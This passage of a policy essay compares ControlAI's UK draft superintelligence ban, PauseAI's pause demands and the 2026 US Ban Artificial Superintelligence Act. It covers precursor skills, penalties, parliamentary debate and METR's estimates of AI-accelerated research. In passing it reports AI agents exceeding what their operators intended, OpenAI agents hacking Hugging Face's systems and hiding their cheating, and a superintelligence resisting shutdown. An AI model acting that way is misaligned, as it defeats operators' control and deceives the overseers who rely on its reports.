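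Under this definition, an AI that could do nothing but hack could still count as superintelligent if it could cripple the intelligence services. Whether a system counts depends on how well the state defends itself, so the same system might become legal after the government upgrades its computers. Clause 3 also doesn't require the AI to act on its own, so a powerful tool used by a hostile spy might qualify. An earlier proposal, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", among other things.

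### Precursors

A law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so most of the draft deals with precursors. These are resources, abilities and lines of research that the draft treats as steps towards superintelligence.

Compute is the first precursor resource, and the Home Secretary could add others. MIRI's agreement would cap the compute in each training run, but ControlAI's draft would only require monitoring. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspects a customer of breaking the law would have to report the suspicion, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

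The draft lists four precursor skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The AI must be able to use the skill independently, with people playing at most a nominal part or just carrying out its instructions. An agent that breaks into a network on its own would count, but not a chatbot that helps a human hacker write code.

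The third kind of precursor, an accelerant, is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant. This category covers AI that shapes the aims or methods of the research when no person has specified or approved them before "each material stage". A company could keep using AI in its research if a human approved every stage, but how much this would slow the research depends on what counts as a stage. A company running hundreds of experiments overnight would lose most of the speed it gains from AI if each experiment were a stage, but little would change if a stage were a whole project.

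Under the bill, intentionally pursuing an accelerant would be a crime even if nobody wants to build superintelligence. The penalties would be the same as for intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence. An individual could get up to life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved, and normally destroy them.

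### Safety codes and test scores in court

Under clause 7(3), a company accused of intentional development could not defend itself by showing that it had followed a voluntary safety code or that it meant the work to be beneficial. Companies' own safety frameworks would therefore help them very little in court.

When a court decides whether a company was reckless, clause 8(4) requires it to consider any extra precautions the company took, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing one. In its defence, a company could cite having filtered hacking manuals out of its training data, but not having put safeguards around a model it trained anyway.

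Under clause 13(3), the Home Secretary may set test thresholds for precursor skills, but test results are not conclusive evidence. A good score therefore does not prove that a model is safe, a point Barnett and Thiergart also make, and a prosecutor could not win merely by pointing to a bad score.

ControlAI still uses capability thresholds, but without numbers. An improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase, and ministers gain emergency powers when a skill approaches a level that poses a material risk to national security. A company can't train a model right up to these thresholds, because nobody can say exactly where they are. This imprecision is useful for safety but awkward in a law that can put people in prison for life. When sentencing, the judge must consider any voluntary precautions the offender took to limit the risk.

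### A company whose new model is better at hacking

Suppose a company in London trains a new coding model. Its previous model could break into 15 out of 100 practice networks without human help, and the new one can break into 40. Nobody thinks it could defeat the army or the police, so it is not a superintelligence under clause 3. But breaking into networks is a precursor skill, and most experts would call the rise from 15 to 40 a meaningful increase.

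If the company was trying to make the model materially better at hacking, which is a precursor skill, clause 7(2) treats that work as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Wanting to help customers find and fix their own security flaws is no defence under clause 7(3).

If the company only wanted better code and the hacking came as a side effect, the charge would be recklessness. Because the model did get better at hacking, clause 8(2) presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. It could easily do so if the company broke the Home Secretary's rules, which must cover the filtering of training data and stop developers from rewarding a model for hacking. The rules must also deal with harmless skills that carry over to dangerous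 ones, such as coding, so a developer might have to limit a model's coding ability to limit its hacking.

A careful company might have committed no crime, but the Home Secretary could still order it to stop using the model for up to six months, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. The draft also requires a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter companies from admitting accidents. Only companies that had taken the required precautions could benefit from the scheme.

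### Is the draft too broad?

Most people can see why the law might restrict hacking. The skill of acquiring money, however, includes controlling "revenue-generating activity" that brings in enough to pay for services or staff, which could describe an AI agent that runs a small online shop. High-risk technology includes vehicles that can cause physical harm, and the AI only has to be able to "procure" them, so on a literal reading an agent that can buy a van might qualify. A court would probably resist this reading, since the technology must also present a substantial risk, but companies would still have to take it into account. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI already in use has the traits the US bill would ban.

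The rules on individual liability are also broad. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence is treated as having committed it. A junior engineer would have a defence only if they showed that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid contributing. The draft leaves much of the detail to the Home Secretary, whose rules on precautions would take effect unless Parliament objected.

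Most of ControlAI's answers are in the draft itself. The Home Secretary must explain to Parliament what danger each precaution addresses and why the precautions go no further than necessary, and must review that explanation every six months. The burden on a company must be proportionate to the risk. The definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects. These limits are sensible, but most apply to the precautions in clause 13 and not to the offence in clause 7, which carries the life sentence. ControlAI could fix this without weakening its main idea, for instance by requiring that an improvement in a skill bring a model measurably closer to threatening the state. It would also need to correct several wrong cross-references, including one in the clause that sets the penalties for automated AI research.

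Another objection is that the ban would not cover a company that did all its work abroad. A company that directed a foreign project from London might still commit an offence if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the bill, concedes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own. The draft would require the government to seek one and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. It contains no expiry date or conditions for lifting the ban, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it.

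### The bill in Parliament

ControlAI's campaign had already reached the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, and Hunt urged ministers to take him at his word.

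Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September, under a rule that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The timing helped because in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), published the day before, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told MPs about several AI agents that summer that went beyond what their operators intended, including at least one at the government's own AI Security Institute. Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word. It has "capability" in place of "capabilities", with no apparent change in substance.

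On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. More than 125 lawmakers back ControlAI's general campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which a lawmaker can support without wanting a ban.

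The government had already refused to back a ban. On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. In a written answer on 28 September, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Wood repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That approach is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's, which tries to stop a system before anyone can use it. Ministers had still not settled on an alternative in October, when Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

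The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. It seems never to have taken place, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject. Missing a second reading would be normal for a backbencher's bill, because such bills rarely get enough time to become law without the government's help. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, used the later debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

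By 30 November, Burnham shared the concern behind clause 6. Speaking to a parliamentary committee that day, he read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

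Burnham proposed guardrails rather than a ban. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four that he wants other countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Human control means that people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Sobel argues for the bill on the grounds that nobody could step in against a superintelligence, because it would resist being shut down.

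## PauseAI's demands and the US bill to pause and ban

ControlAI's draft law would let a company train ever larger models as long as it avoided the precursors. PauseAI wants to stop companies from building large models until people know how to build them safely. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a bill that combines elements of both, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced models.

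### What PauseAI would pause

PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March 2023. A general model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (weights), if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developer could expect its abilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as software that detects cancer in medical images, would stay legal. PauseAI chose not to define "narrow" because companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition.

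PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval for each deployment of a model and each training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters. A model of that size can run on a phone, so developers far from the frontier would need approval too. PauseAI would also ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models, partly because both measures would slow the industry down.

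The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, falls below both numerical limits but is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer in December 2026 needs only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to match what 10^25 FLOP could achieve when PauseAI published its proposal. Only the test of expected abilities would cover such a model, and PauseAI and MIRI both admit that a limit on abilities is tricky to enforce.

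In 2025 PauseAI changed its main demand to a pause on the most powerful general systems. This wording can't go out of date the way the earlier demand could, but a treaty would still have to define which systems it covered.

### What would end the pause

Under PauseAI's proposal, development could resume only once people know how to build these systems safely and the systems are under democratic control. A safe superintelligence that belonged to one company or one country would fail the second condition.

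PauseAI describes the first condition in several ways. Its proposal would allow training only if developers can guarantee safety. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI asks in one place for a "good enough consensus" that people know how to align AI of any power, and in another for AI that is "provably safe", which is a very different standard. Nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall, and if PauseAI wants that kind of certainty, the pause will probably last forever. PauseAI accepts this possibility. It says that alignment may be unsolvable and that, if it is, nobody should ever train such systems.

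A good enough consensus is easier to reach, but someone has to set a threshold for how much remaining doubt is acceptable. PauseAI's demand would therefore still depend on the kind of judgement about acceptable risk that the three groups distrust. The demand would still improve on the companies' frameworks, because a public body would make the judgement before training began, and the developer would have to stop if the evidence was unclear.

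Like MIRI's agreement, a pause could slow the safety research that might allow it to end. PauseAI replies that the agency could approve some larger training runs "if we can assure their safety". This is somewhat circular, since researchers are supposed to learn how to assure safety from those runs. It could work if each approved run were only slightly larger than the last, which is close to the staged approach that Carlsmith favours.

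The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, sets similar conditions for lifting a prohibition. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill against new data centres. The main difference is that the Statement covers only superintelligence, while PauseAI would also halt the models that come before it.

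PauseAI says that 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause, but it doesn't give the question wording, the sample or the date, so public support is hard to judge from these figures. The wording matters because someone might support a six-month pause and oppose one that could last for decades.

### Rivals, faster chips and concentrated power

The most common objection is that a country that pauses alone gives its rivals the lead. PauseAI largely agrees, warning that a less cooperative country might then be the first to build human-level AI. It lists a national pause with this result among the compromises that could be worse than no pause. Yet in its proposal, PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause "right now". These positions are consistent only if a national pause would lead to a treaty before rivals caught up. Scher and colleagues expect rivals to catch up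 within about six months.

PauseAI would use economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force against countries that break the treaty. Some of the people it wants to restrain say they would welcome an international slowdown. Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

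The evidence from China is mixed. After a November meeting with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. Such guardrails would fall far short of a pause. Days before the meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

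Another objection concerns the end of the pause. Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, points out that the computing power a dollar can buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of this improvement immediately, and AI might advance faster than anyone could make it safe.

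Better algorithms would make the jump much larger. If they also kept improving threefold a year, the same money would go

16 × 3^10 ≈ 940,000 times

as far after ten years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1,000. Progress would probably be slower than this during a pause, because researchers could not test their ideas on the largest models. But even a small fraction of it would let many more people break the rules.

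PauseAI replies that it would also pause the relevant hardware and algorithm research, and that nobody should lift the pause until safety is solved, including for models trained on better chips. Waiting until then works if people have learned to align AI "no matter how powerful" it is. Pausing the research is harder to put into practice. PauseAI suggests banning the publication of dangerous algorithms by the same means that governments use against illegal pornography. A police officer can recognise an illegal image, but even an expert may not see which mathematical shortcut will matter, and the same shortcut could improve the narrow AI that PauseAI wants to keep.

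Some critics worry more about who would hold power during the pause. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. PauseAI shares part of this worry and rejects plans to move all advanced development into a single organisation, since that would create a single point of failure. But an agency that could refuse any deployment in the world would also be very powerful, and PauseAI doesn't explain how voters would control it.

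### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the endorsers, but none of the three campaign groups. On the same day, ControlAI's founder made his own case for a ban in TIME (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

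Under the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first test is broader than the usual definition, because a system could beat humans in "most" domains while remaining worse than people at many things. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader still. It covered systems that "match" humans across a broad range of tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so.

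The bill's pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a figure also used by PauseAI and the European Union's AI Act. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A well-organised government could therefore end it without any progress in alignment research, which PauseAI would require before its own proposed pause ended.

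After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved.

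Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement, but the American pause would start immediately. PauseAI warns about this kind of national pause. The sponsors also want export controls, which might slow China down, though a Chinese company close behind would already have many of the chips it needs.

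### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", even after the pause ends. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and companies could not use one internally.

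Reason magazine objects that the bill would make current AI illegal by the sponsors' own account, because their press release says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much today's models accelerate research at Anthropic. Its team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)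 reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace instead of 2. AI would then be multiplying its progress by

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67,

so a year's progress would otherwise take about 20 months. A court might well call that a great acceleration. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. If AI were again responsible for 80% of the increase, a year's progress would take less than 16 months without it. Some ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration as low as 1.1, which nobody would call great.

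The estimate also calls for caution because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly.

As Reason points out, the word "greatly" applies only to accelerating research, so a system that automates research would be illegal however small the effect. A defence lawyer could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, which METR's findings don't establish. That reading is reasonable, but the sponsors' press release would make it harder to defend.

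The company would then have to address the other traits. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face's systems also tried to hide their cheating, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. *Reason* therefore seems right that the bill would outlaw some models already in use, even if a court read the research clause narrowly. The bill also bans possession, so someone who had downloaded a capable open model could be breaking the law too.

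Supporters of a ban could reply that a precursor rule is supposed to apply early. In practice, it could apply while catastrophic risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the bill, such a warning could be grounds for prosecution. ControlAI's UK draft is more precise because it targets research in which AI makes decisions that no person has approved, so a company could own a model capable of such research as long as it did not do that research.

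### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In early November, the day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support.

A ban limited to automated AI research would avoid most of the arguments about hacking and deception, but when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. To be workable, the narrower ban would have to distinguish an engineer who uses AI to write code from a company that lets AI run its experiments. It would also need inspectors inside the companies, because the research happens before any product goes on sale. Kinniment,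 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so a ban that relied on a measured speed-up would be difficult to enforce.

The full bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also hope to make the ban an issue in the next presidential election. Sanders said candidates "have got to start talking about it now".
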